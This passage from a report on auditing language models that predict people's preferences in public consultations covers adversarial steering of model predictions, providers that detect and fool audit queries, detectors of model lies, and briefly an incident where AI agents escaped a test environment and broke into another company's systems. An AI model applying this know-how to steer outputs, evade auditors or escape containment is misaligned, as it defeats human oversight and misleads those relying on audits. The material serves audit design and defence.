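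Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show that removing every such opportunity can greatly reduce total satisfaction. In the worst case, a fully strategyproof method that learns from *k* people achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total. They propose taking a median of people's estimated preferences, which limits the effect of one exaggerated report and is approximately strategyproof under certain assumptions. But a median favours the middle of the group, so it isn't well suited to a slate that should also represent minorities.

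The theorem shows only that a profitable lie exists in some situation, not how often one arises or how much it changes the result. Under some voting rules, such a lie is also computationally hard to find. The useful quantity for an auditor is how much steering the model adds to what the voting rule already permits. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) offers a way to measure the steering that the voting rule permits. It scores strategic ballots by computing exactly how the result would have changed, without relying on anyone's judgment.

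An auditor can separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the model by treating the predictions made from honest answers as everyone's ballots. Suppose the statement favouring fewer restrictions has a predicted score, its 100th-highest rating, of 50, and the wellbeing statement leads with 70. If the twenty volunteers could vote directly, they would all give their statement 100. Its score would then be the original 80th-highest rating, say 62, which is not enough to win. When the volunteers instead rewrite their answers and the model predicts from them, the score rises to 75. The voting rule accounts for 12 points of the increase and the model for the other 13, without which the slate would not change. The result also shows that the volunteers' answers changed the predictions for other people, because twenty people who affected only their own predictions couldn't have raised the score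 above 62.

The model could also make manipulation harder. A direct voter sees each statement and can plan a dishonest rating, while a participant in generative social choice writes answers before most of the candidate statements exist. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who supply preference data become strategic once they understand how the system combines it. Organisers still have good reasons to publish their method, so the testers should know it too.

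Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard against a corrupted model. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the finished slate, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if the votes on participants' statements didn't show that it had neglected a large enough group. Otherwise, the organiser could choose a slate that was proportional for the statements people had voted on. The process would then do no worse than a conventional one, however badly someone had corrupted the model's output. However, 100 people could coordinate to block the slate by pretending that it neglected them. The safeguard would also require many more human ratings, which the model was supposed to reduce.

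*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recommends a less demanding version, in which a random group of participants reviews the slate, the slate is revised, and everyone then votes on whether to endorse it, with a minimum turnout. A majority could still endorse a slate that fails the 100 objectors, so this protects small groups less than Fish and colleagues' condition does.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

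If the twenty volunteers fail, the model may be robust, or the volunteers may have been bad at attacking it. Wang and colleagues' results show how a failed attack can mislead an auditor. Their main target was Jev, a model that returns only a decision or a score. In earlier work, openly inserted instructions had steered just 1.8 percent of Jev's decisions to the attacker's chosen answer, so an auditor who had tried only those would have passed it. But comments that added no facts and merely argued for a different reading overturned 34.7 percent of Jev's correct decisions, and between 47 and 67 percent on five other models.

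The successful attackers could query the model up to 100 times per case and see how its probabilities changed. An ordinary participant can't do that with the organiser's system, but someone who guesses which model it uses could practise on the public version. Testers should therefore have at least the same access as those attackers.

If 20 independent attempts to steer the prediction all fail, the auditor can be 95 percent confident only that similar attempts would succeed less than about 14 percent of the time. After 300 failures, that limit falls to about 1 percent. Neither limit covers methods that nobody tried, so the auditor also needs testers with different skills, including some with experience of attacking language models and some who know the topic well enough to argue persuasively.

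The auditor should publish how many people took part, how experienced they were, how long they worked, how many attempts they made and what they knew about the system. Readers can then tell whether the test took an afternoon or a month. The auditor only needs to publish the general types of attack, and can send the texts that worked privately to the organiser.

To check whether the testers can find weaknesses, the auditor can give them a second copy of the system with a known flaw, such as a prompt that lets one participant's text affect other people's predictions, without telling them which copy is which. If they miss the flaw, their failure to steer the real system's predictions is only weak evidence that the system resists steering.

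Even a strong result does not stay valid for long. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* notes that attackers can study any published detector and write text to get past it. The auditor should therefore repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the defences change, and give the new testers everything the public has learned since the last test.

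## Audits when the provider can recognise the test questions

The tests so far assume that the auditor receives the same predictions as the organiser. A provider that recognises the auditor's requests can treat them differently. In the running example, it could answer the auditor's 3,000 requests with an expensive model and produce the 134,000 predictions behind the slate with a cheap one. The auditor would then truthfully report good accuracy for a model that was not used to choose the slate.

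The provider can often recognise an auditor's requests easily, because they may come from a separate account, arrive all at once, or concern only the 300 people who gave held-out responses. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta deleted scam advertisements after learning which searches Japanese regulators were using to find them.

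Most research on this problem deals with fairness audits of models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. A dishonest provider knows which answers would pass such an audit, since it only has to approve both groups at similar rates. Some checks of an extrapolating model are just as easy to fake. If the auditor reorders a participant's answers to see whether the prediction changes, a provider that notices can return the old prediction. Comparing predictions with held-out answers is harder to fake because the provider doesn't know those answers.

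### What a single channel can show

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with a single query channel learns only about that channel. Their argument assumes that the provider knows the questions and the rule for passing. If the provider's real answers pass, it returns them. If they fail, it looks for answers that would pass and returns those instead. The auditor sees passing answers either way, so it can't tell whether they are real. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the provider can do the same with those.

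The altered answers also look normal when examined one by one. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors to recognise when a developer had replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Detectors given only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however much data and computing power they had, while access to the model's internals helped. The models were small classifiers trained on artificial data, but the difficulty isn't specific to them, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show which question produced it.

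A provider may need to alter very few answers. Godinot and colleagues give a lower bound for an audit that compares how often a model says yes to two groups:

*m* ≥ (*d* − *ε*) × *n*ₘᵢₙ

Here *m* is the number of answers the provider must alter, *d* is the true gap between the groups, *ε* is the largest gap the auditor will accept, and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the number of questions about the smaller group. In an audit of 400 questions, with 200 about each group, one altered answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point, so two altered answers can hide a gap that is one percentage point over the limit.

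A provider that recognises the test questions can fake results more easily for a small group. If only 20 of the 400 queries concern a minority, altering one answer moves that group's rate by 5 percentage points, and altering two can hide an excess of 10 points. An auditor who oversamples a minority to get a more precise estimate therefore also makes the result harder to fake.

### Questions with known answers

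A verification query is an audit question whose true answer the auditor already knows and the provider cannot pick out. In a fairness audit, the auditor might have obtained the answer earlier by using the service as an ordinary customer. If the provider returns something else during the audit, the auditor has caught it. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance of this as:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

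- *n* is the number of queries in the audit.
- *m* is the number of answers the provider alters.
- *k* is the number of verification queries among the *n*.
- *q* is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a verification query, so *q* = 1 means they are perfectly disguised.

*m*/*n* is the chance that the provider alters any particular answer. Multiplying it by *q* allows for the verification queries that the provider recognises and answers honestly. One minus this product is the chance that a verification query reveals nothing, and raising that to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* queries reveal nothing.

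With 400 queries and *q* = 1, the results are:

| Verification queries | Two altered answers | Twenty altered answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 30 | 14% | 79% |
| 100 | 39% | 99% |

In a balanced audit, twenty altered answers could hide an excess of 10 points. Deception on that scale is fairly easy to catch, but catching only two alterations 95 percent of the time would require the auditor to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 questions. Disguising the verification queries also matters, because if the provider recognises half of 30 queries, the chance of catching twenty alterations falls from 79 to 53 percent.

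For an extrapolating model, participants' own answers can serve as verification queries. Unlike the queries in the formula, they show whether a prediction is right, not whether the provider altered it. Unaltered predictions can also be wrong, so a single mismatch doesn't prove tampering, and the auditor has to compare average errors. These queries are useful because nobody can look up an answer that a participant hasn't yet given.

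### Other evidence the provider does not control

The auditor can compare the answers it receives with a second source of the model's outputs, such as a consultation organiser's log of the predictions it used. The auditor would resubmit the requests behind 200 of those predictions through the audit channel and count how many of the new predictions differ noticeably from the log.

Some answers will differ even if the provider is honest. Suppose answers to repeated requests normally differ by more than 5 points in 4 percent of cases. The auditor would then expect about 8 such differences in 200 cases and would rarely see more than 13, so 30 would suggest that the audit channel was running something else.

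Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that this kind of test can work with an imperfect second source, but the auditor must estimate the normal error rate independently. If the provider could persuade the auditor that 15 percent of predictions normally differ, 30 differences would look normal. In their simulation, a model predicted people's incomes, and the provider changed 32 percent of its unfavourable predictions for women to favourable ones. The auditor had a 70 percent chance of detecting this with 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries. A provider that altered only a few predictions would be much harder to catch.

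The method also needs a log that the provider can't edit. When the organiser runs the model itself, its log isn't an independent source.

Another remedy relies on the auditor's private knowledge of what plausible answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a private set of cases with known correct outcomes and becomes suspicious if the model gets too many of them wrong. The set has to stay private because a provider that knows what the auditor considers plausible can choose answers that are both plausible and fair.

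A provider can still deceive an auditor who has private knowledge. In experiments with census data and photographs, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the audit grew from 100 cases to 5,000, the gap a provider could hide fell towards zero in only one of the four setups presented. In that setup the task was easy, so honest models made few errors and altered answers stood out. Predicting opinions is hard, and an auditor who has to allow for large honest errors will also let some altered answers through.

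### Hiding the questions in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the provider answers a large set of questions without learning which ones count. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in someone's database without revealing which entry. With 2,000 possible questions and an audit of 400, it works like this:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the 2,000 questions.
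2. The provider answers all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code that fixes the table's contents without revealing them.
3. The auditor chooses 400 questions at random. For each one, it sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else.
4. The provider multiplies the table by the encrypted list without decrypting it. If the answers were 1, 0, 1 and the list were 0, 0, 1, the result would be 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, the third answer. The provider sees neither the list nor the result.
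5. The auditor decrypts the result and uses the digest to confirm that the provider used the original table. It then calculates the gap from the 400 answers.

This adds little computation, because the provider runs its model normally and only the lookup uses encryption. A lookup took about a millisecond for a small table and under four seconds for an 8-gigabyte table.

In seven simulated audits, hiding the questions roughly doubled the chance of catching the provider. With 50 verification queries, the chance rose from 68 to 90 percent in an audit for racial bias in predictions of reoffending. It rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent in an audit of hate-speech detection, where the smaller group made up about 8 percent of the questions and the gap was already tiny. An audit of a consultation with a 5 percent minority could face the same difficulty.

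The improvement comes from the provider's uncertainty about which questions the auditor will draw. To guard against an unlucky draw, the provider has to alter a larger share of the answers, which raises the chance of detection. Enlarging the set does not by itself raise that share, because doubling the number of questions also doubles the number of answers the provider has to alter. In the simulations, the provider wanted an 80 percent chance of passing, and the numbers of altered answers correspond to erasing the whole gap instead of half of it. A provider willing to accept a 50 percent chance of failing could alter about the same share as before. The theorem behind these figures proves that a certain number of alterations is enough to pass, but not that fewer would fail.

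The digest provides much of the protection because it fixes all the provider's answers, so the provider can't change them even if it learns which ones the auditor chose. The encrypted lookup keeps that choice secret even afterwards, which is useful if the auditor wants to reuse the questions. A consultation that collects new human answers doesn't need the encrypted lookup.

### Committing to predictions before asking people

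A commitment is a short code that the provider calculates from a file and publishes. The code reveals nothing about the file's contents, and the provider can't feasibly find a different file that matches it. When the provider later releases the file, anyone can check that it matches the code.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined audits in which a provider commits to a model and then proves how well it performs. A provider that had seen the test data before committing could build a model that scored over 99 percent on the test and under 30 percent on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. They also proved that a provider can't gain this way if the test data is independent of the model and its training data.

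An organiser could apply the same principle to a consultation. In the running example, the steps would be:

1. Before the participants answer any questions, the provider commits to the model version, the prompts and the rule for choosing the slate.
2. After the run, the provider puts all 134,000 predictions in a table and publishes a commitment to it.
3. The auditor draws 300 participants at random, using numbers that nobody could have known earlier, such as the result of a later public lottery. Each person rates ten statements drawn from those for which the table holds a prediction about them.
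4. Once the ratings are in, the provider opens the table to the auditor, who checks it against the commitment and compares the predictions with the ratings.
5. The auditor applies the rule for choosing the slate to the table and confirms that it produces the published slate.

The recalculation in the last step prevents the deception described at the start of this section. A provider could still put predictions from an expensive model in the table, but the slate would then have to follow from those predictions too. Neither the draw nor the answers exist when the provider commits, so it can't tailor the table to the questions and can pass only by predicting well.

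*ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for auditing banks' lending models, proposes that a bank commit to its data before a random number determines which batches it must prove results for, so that the bank can't pick favourable ones. The paper tested the proofs on 32,768 mortgage records and measured a gap between groups within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. It did not test the protection against picking favourable batches.

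A random draw can still include too few ratings from a small group. About 15 of the 300 people would object to chatbot companions, and perhaps two of them would rate the ban. To solve this, the auditor can open the table, find the closest contests, and ask all 15 objectors to rate the ban and the wellbeing statement in a further round of questions. It can then compare their answers with the predictions. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average for 15 people has a margin of error of about ±13, so a 40-point error on the ban would stand out. Choosing these questions before the commitment would be risky, because the provider might learn of the choice and adjust those predictions.

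The protocol also depends on who contacts the participants. The provider can't change its predictions after the draw, but if it knew who was in the sample, it could pressure people or discourage some from replying. If the organiser and the provider are the same body, someone else should hold the contact details and collect the ratings.

### Proving which model made the predictions

The commitment to the table doesn't show where the predictions came from. An organiser that dislikes the ban could run several prompts, keep the predictions that exclude the ban and claim that they came from the prompt it committed to. The auditor can rerun a sample of predictions with the committed prompt, but if the provider controls the model that answers, it could again recognise the test questions and answer them differently.

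A zero-knowledge proof could close this gap. It would let the provider prove, without revealing anything else, that the committed model produced the prediction in the table when given the committed prompt and a participant's answers.

Such proofs are becoming practical. *Sable* (2026) reports that FlashProve, which produces them, takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). For a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, that is about 18 seconds per prediction on the same hardware. Proving all 134,000 predictions would take four weeks on one machine, but proving only the 3,000 that the auditor checks would take about 15 hours. The auditor draws those 3,000 after the commitment, so the provider can't know in advance which ones it will have to prove.

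The proof may not describe the exact model people use. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that FlashProve and similar systems prove a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whose outputs can differ from those of the ordinary version. An organiser could avoid this mismatch by using the whole-number version for the consultation. Song's alternative works with the ordinary version and checks a random sample of the computation, but at its default settings a provider could skip just under half the work and still pass. None of these proofs shows that a prediction is accurate, so the auditor still has to ask people what they prefer.

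### When the provider changes the model later

The commitments cover only one run. If the organiser asks the same provider for new predictions next year, the provider could use a different model, and the earlier result would not apply to that model.

An auditor can't remove the risk of manipulation by choosing questions cleverly. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a provider that answers honestly during a fairness audit and then switches to a model that gives the same answers to the audited questions but different answers elsewhere. They prove that if the provider's type of model can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions limits the later change better than random sampling does. For example, if the auditor has checked 10 percent of all possible cases in each group, two models that agree on every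 audited case can still differ by 180 points in the gap between the groups, which can range from −100 to +100 points.

This is the worst case, since a provider also wants its model to be useful. But in tests of four kinds of model on three small datasets, the more flexible ones were generally easier to manipulate. Language models weren't in the study, but they are far more flexible than the decision trees and linear models that were, so random sampling is probably the best an auditor can do with them too.

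Rerunning 500 fixed predictions every week works well for catching accidental changes but is weak against a dishonest provider, who could recognise the repeated requests and use the old model only for those. The provider could also divert only some of the organiser's requests to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats this partial diversion as a separate problem from replacing the model for everyone, because the auditor has to estimate how much of the traffic the provider diverted.

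An auditor can look for signs of a substitute model in the text a service returns. In *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies measured how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, and counted the responses that stood out. When a substitute answered 10 percent of 200 requests, the method caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, it never caught an older release of the same model.

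The method needs a copy of the advertised model and responses long enough to analyse, but a discriminative query returns only a number, so the auditor would have to request text separately. The provider could recognise these requests and pass them to the advertised model. For a new consultation, it would be more reliable to repeat the commitments and ask a new sample of participants.

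## What data and model internals each check needs

An auditor needs the table of predictions to recalculate a slate, and a way to reach participants to ask them new questions. The organiser or the provider controls both. Access to the prompts, the logs and the participants usually matters more for auditing an extrapolating model than access to its weights (the numbers it learns during training), though arguments about audit access often focus on weights.

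### Published results

An auditor who has only the published slate can show it to a new sample of people and ask whether any statement captures their view. If those who object to chatbot companions find no statement that suits them, the auditor has found a gap but can't tell what caused it. The model may have underrated a statement proposing a ban on companions or never written one, or the organiser may have recruited too few objectors.

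How much else an organiser publishes depends partly on professional rules. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) sets disclosure standards for survey researchers in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June. Under the code, responses that researchers generate, infer or model with AI don't count as research participants. This seems to cover predicted ratings, although the code's own examples are digital twins and synthetic responses. Researchers who publish such data must disclose:

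- the number of human responses
- how they generated the AI responses
- which tasks the AI performed
- at which steps researchers validated the AI's output, and how they did it.

They also shouldn't call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey".

AAPOR's code sets no minimum accuracy, and researchers who lack the validation information can comply by disclosing that they lack it. AAPOR's members pledge to follow the code, but a technology company that runs its own consultation may not have signed up to it.

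An AAPOR task force had proposed a longer list a month earlier. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers also report the model version, prompts, settings, number of runs and computer code, and urge journals to require this. Researchers who use a vendor's closed tool may leave out details they can't obtain if they explain what is missing. Most of these items are not in the code, but an auditor needs nearly all of them for a perturbation test.

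### Queries, configuration and logs

An auditor who can query the model can run a held-out comparison of its predictions with newly recruited people's answers to the organiser's questions. The queries have to use the organiser's own prompt, because changing the prompt changes the system being tested, as Boehmer and colleagues showed with two prompts.

Auditors also benefit from seeing the probabilities behind each answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that these probabilities let auditors estimate a model's behaviour more accurately than sampling answers does. If a model has a 60% chance of giving a rating of 3 and a 40% chance of giving a 4, one request that returns the probabilities gives the exact average. An auditor who sees only one rating per request would need about 92 requests to estimate that average to within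 0.1.

The full configuration includes the prompts, the settings, the exact model version and the code that selects the slate. An auditor who has it can change one part at a time and measure the effect on the slate. The auditor can also find some errors that queries alone would not reveal, however many were sent. For example, the organiser's software might discard any candidate statement containing the word "ban" before the model scores it, which would keep the objectors' statement off the slate even if the model's predictions were perfect.

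The auditor needs logs of every run, including the discarded ones. The configuration contains only the winning prompt, so it doesn't show whether the organiser tried five prompts and published the most convenient slate. The auditor also needs a way to check that the logs are complete. If the organiser rents the model, the provider's invoice can help. One run takes about 134,000 predictions, so a bill for 670,000 suggests five runs.

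### Participants' answers and the ability to recontact them

Three checks require participants' submissions. The auditor reorders the answers, inserts hostile text into test copies, and measures the model's error for subgroups that share an opinion, such as the 100 objectors.

Participants have not rated every statement, so the auditor must be able to recontact them to learn, for example, what the objectors think of a rejected ban. Testing the model on new recruits can show how well it predicts people in general, but not whether it was right about the people whose predicted ratings decided this slate. Recontacting participants also lets the auditor measure the test–retest ceiling.

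Organisers have to plan for this before the consultation starts. If the consent form doesn't mention follow-up questions or outside auditors, they may have no right to pass on contact details later.

### Training data and weights

An auditor can use the training data to check whether the model was trained on the test answers. This check is unnecessary if the auditor collects new answers after the provider has finalised the model. Training data is more useful when the provider has trained the model on participants' ratings, because the auditor can then look for dishonest ratings.

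The training procedure can also reveal a problem to test for. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives an example from Facebook, which around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. For an extrapolating model, the warning sign might be training that minimises average error. Eliminating the 40-point error for the objectors would lower the average by only 2 points, so such training gives little weight to that error.

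An auditor with the model's weights can run the model independently, record its internal activity, and calculate which small changes to a prompt would shift a prediction most. This access makes it easier to find attacks and to search for information about a person that the model uses but does not reveal.

| Check | Minimum access | What stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| New people judge the slate | Published slate | Groups the slate leaves out |
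| Held-out comparison with new people | Queries through the organiser's configuration | Poor predictions in general |
| Held-out comparison for one run | Prediction log and a way to recontact participants | Wrong predictions about rejected statements |
| Subgroup error | The same, plus submissions or demographic details | Errors that cancel out in the average |
| Perturbation test | Queries, configuration and submissions | Dependence on one prompt or model version |
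| Recalculation of the slate | Prediction log and selection code | Filters and manual changes |
| Search for discarded runs | Complete run logs | Selection of a convenient result |
| Adversarial test | Queries, configuration and a copy of the submissions | Steering by participants |
| Check for memorised answers | Training data, or human answers newer than the model | Scores that overstate accuracy |
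| Search for unsuspected group cues | Weights and internal activity | Cues that nobody thought to vary |

Auditors often describe their access as black-, grey- or white-box, but these terms can mislead because their definitions vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" to mean a limited view of a model's inner workings, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean logs, prompts and configuration without the weights. The second kind of access is far more useful for checking a slate, so an audit report should list what the auditor had access to.

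### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access can't support strong assurances. Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Queries can only produce examples of neutral behaviour as evidence that it doesn't. The auditor would have stronger evidence if a classifier couldn't tell conservative from liberal users by reading the model's internal activity.

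*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for every audit and recommends further access only when the audit question requires it. It argues mainly that the same training data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor has to test the finished model. Querying the model does this directly, and the same test works on any model. The paper also says black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice, which is true only if the provider doesn't tailor the system's answers to the auditor.

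Both sides accept that some audits need more than queries. How much more they need depends on what the auditor has to prove. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test. If the auditor presumes that a model complies, the model passes unless the evidence shows otherwise, so the provider gains by supplying as little evidence as possible. Presuming that the model doesn't comply gives the provider a reason to supply more.

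In the running example, suppose the organiser tolerates an average error of up to 15 points within any group. The auditor asks 15 objectors and measures an error of 10 points, with a margin of ±13, so the true error could be as high as 23. This isn't enough evidence to fail the model if the auditor presumes it acceptable, or to pass it if the provider must prove it acceptable. Asking more objectors would narrow the margin, but access to the weights wouldn't, so in the second case the provider would want the auditor to reach all 100.

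The most direct evidence on this dispute comes from Goyal and colleagues, including Sarah Cen, who also co-wrote *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and access to the model's internals. When the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, more queries cut the larger auditors' error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the outputs already contained what the auditor needed.

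Weights should add even less to a held-out comparison, because the prediction is an output and the rating has to come from a person.

Internals helped more when Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without internal activity scored 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Those trained on only 100 transcripts plus activity from one internal layer scored 0.92, and using 3,000 transcripts with one layer raised the score to 0.98. But even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor who builds a detector for known forms of manipulation could therefore miss an unfamiliar one.

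### What researchers have found inside models

Weights are most likely to help auditors check whether a model relies on a participant's group identity. Several studies show that models represent group identity internally. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. When asked, the model named the author's party correctly 64.4 percent of the time. A classifier that read the model's internal activity could tell a random Republican tweet from a random Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but Tam interprets the gap as evidence that the model encodes more about party than its answers show.

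Tam then strengthened or removed the partisan component while the model completed 150 political prompts. Strengthening it in opposite directions could reverse the model's stance on the same policy. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar shifts in the same model. An adjustment derived from English text also shifted the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

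A model's internal activity sometimes predicts people's preferences better than its answers do. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in seven open models, using surveys from six national elections. Estimates from internal activity were often closer to the survey results, but the advantage varied by country, model, party and the details in each voter's profile.

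A model can represent a group accurately without using that information. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 169 demographic groups from Pew surveys. In parts of the model, the distances between groups correlated with the real differences in their opinions, at up to 0.63. Yet replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2 percent of their total error. The clearest sign that identity affected the answers came from combinations of race and political ideology, which the model represented relatively poorly.

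Robbani also compared three ways of estimating how groups defined by age and party had answered a question. The average error was 0.300 for the model's own answers and 0.211 for estimates from its internal activity. Averaging other groups' real answers to the same question, regardless of which group was being predicted, was more accurate than either, with an error of 0.133.

These findings weaken Casper and colleagues' example. Classifiers do find traces of political identity in Llama 3.1 8B, so an auditor of that model can't be reassured by their absence. Finding these traces doesn't show that the model uses them, so the auditor has to change the internal signal and see whether the predictions change. That test can also mislead. Removing Tam's partisan component left some completions with a clear political lean, and when Robbani altered a single component, predictions for groups defined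 by race and religion moved in the wrong direction.

An auditor can often test for group dependence with queries alone. In the running example, the auditor could rewrite 40 participants' answers in a different dialect, ask the participants to confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and compare the model's predictions for the two versions. This method works for any cue the auditor suspects. Access to internals could help find cues that nobody suspected, such as a turn of phrase that the model associates with a religion.

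However the auditor measures a model's dependence on group identity, they need human ratings to interpret the result. Such dependence may be unlawful in itself in a lending decision, but it may be accurate in a prediction of someone's opinion, because older and younger people may really disagree about chatbot companions. It is an error only if the predicted difference between groups is larger or smaller than the real one.

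Tam, Ball and Robbani used models with at most 14 billion parameters and studied tweets or short profiles. A larger model that reads several paragraphs by each participant may rely less on group identity, or may infer it more easily.

### Protecting participants

The material an auditor needs most is also the most private, and removing names isn't enough to make it anonymous. Six age bands, two sexes, four regions and four education levels make 192 combinations. If the 2,000 participants are evenly spread, each combination has about ten people, and adding eight religions reduces that to about one. Written answers can identify people by themselves, for instance when a participant mentions teaching at a village school and having a daughter who uses a companion app.

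AAPOR tells researchers not to disclose anything that could identify participants unless those participants give permission, and to consider what readily available AI tools can do. It also expects members to remove identifying variables and share datasets on request so that others can verify their claims. Members may withhold the data for up to a year, and a company could train a chatbot on the resulting rules in that time.

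Removing identifying details from text, such as a mention of a village school or a daughter, may change the rating the model predicts. Someone the participants trust with the originals could run the model on both versions and report how far the predictions differ. If the differences are no larger than those between repeated runs on the same text, the auditor can use the redacted version. Otherwise, the auditor would have to read the originals in a secure room, on a computer that doesn't allow copying, and take away only group averages. Even averages can expose people in very small groups, so the auditor should set a minimum group size for publication.

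### Protecting the provider's secrets

Casper and colleagues describe ways for auditors to study a model while its weights stay with the provider. An auditor could develop tests on a mock version, then send them to the provider to run on the real model. This arrangement needs careful design, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work at the company under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts.

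On-site access doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

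Staged access would limit what each side has to reveal. The auditor could start with the configuration and logs, then recontact participants about the closest contests, and ask for internals only if the results pointed to a cue it couldn't identify through queries. Goyal and colleagues suggest an auditor might sometimes accept more queries instead of deeper access. Their results support this for gaps between groups, but much less for detecting lies, where more transcripts usually didn't make up for missing internals.

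Many organisers can't grant access to the weights. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a company that deploys someone else's model typically holds the logs and prompts but not the weights or training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that leading developers still decide whether to give outsiders access to their systems, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition is making companies less open about their models.

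An organiser that rents a model can support most of the checks in the table, because it controls the prompts, the selection code and the contact with participants. It should secure the right to share its logs and to let an auditor send queries through its account. To let the auditor search the model's internals, it would need a model with published weights. Attackers could study that model too, but a closed model offers only partial protection, since Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from work on open models. The organiser must choose between an open and a closed model before the consultation, because an auditor who inspects a different model afterwards cannot be sure the findings apply to the one that produced the slate.

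## Who could audit, judged by existing auditors

Rights to share logs and recontact participants are useful only if a suitable auditor can use them, so before the consultation begins, an organiser has to consider who that will be. A good auditor has no financial stake in the result, can reach the right people, knows how to test a language model, can insist on seeing the evidence and has the participants' trust.

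### The candidates

| Candidate | Financial interest | Human sample | Technical skill | Power to compel access | Standing with participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University team | Usually small, unless AI companies fund it | Has to buy one | High | None | Fairly good |
| Survey institute | Its work loses value if simulation replaces polls | Excellent | High on sampling, mixed on models | None | Good |
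| Panel company | Sells access to human respondents | Its own panel | High on sampling, mixed on models | None | Low |
| AI evaluation organisation | Needs AI companies' goodwill, sometimes their money | Has to buy one | High on models, mixed on surveys | Only by contract | Low outside the field |
| Professional body | Its members sell surveys | Through its members | High among members | Over members only | Low |
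| Accounting firm | Wants to keep the client | Has to buy one | High on records, low on opinions | Only by contract | Mixed |
| Regulator | None directly | Has to buy one | Mixed | Strong, where a law applies | Depends on the government |
| Panel of participants | None | The participants themselves | Low | Little | High |

An auditor checking a single run needs ratings from the organiser's own 2,000 participants, so the human sample is less of an obstacle than it seems. A university team with the participants' contact details is better placed to collect these ratings than a polling company with a large panel of other people. The polling company would be better for testing whether the slate suits a wider population, such as all of a chatbot's users.

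Accounting firms know little about predicting opinions, but they are used to checking that records are complete, which a search for discarded runs requires. Consultancies have already moved into AI evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of its evaluators, along with SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Accountants' own work is also checked. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that government agencies oversee auditors in some industries, and gives the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States as an example. That board oversees financial audits, though, so it wouldn't review an accounting firm's report on an extrapolating model.

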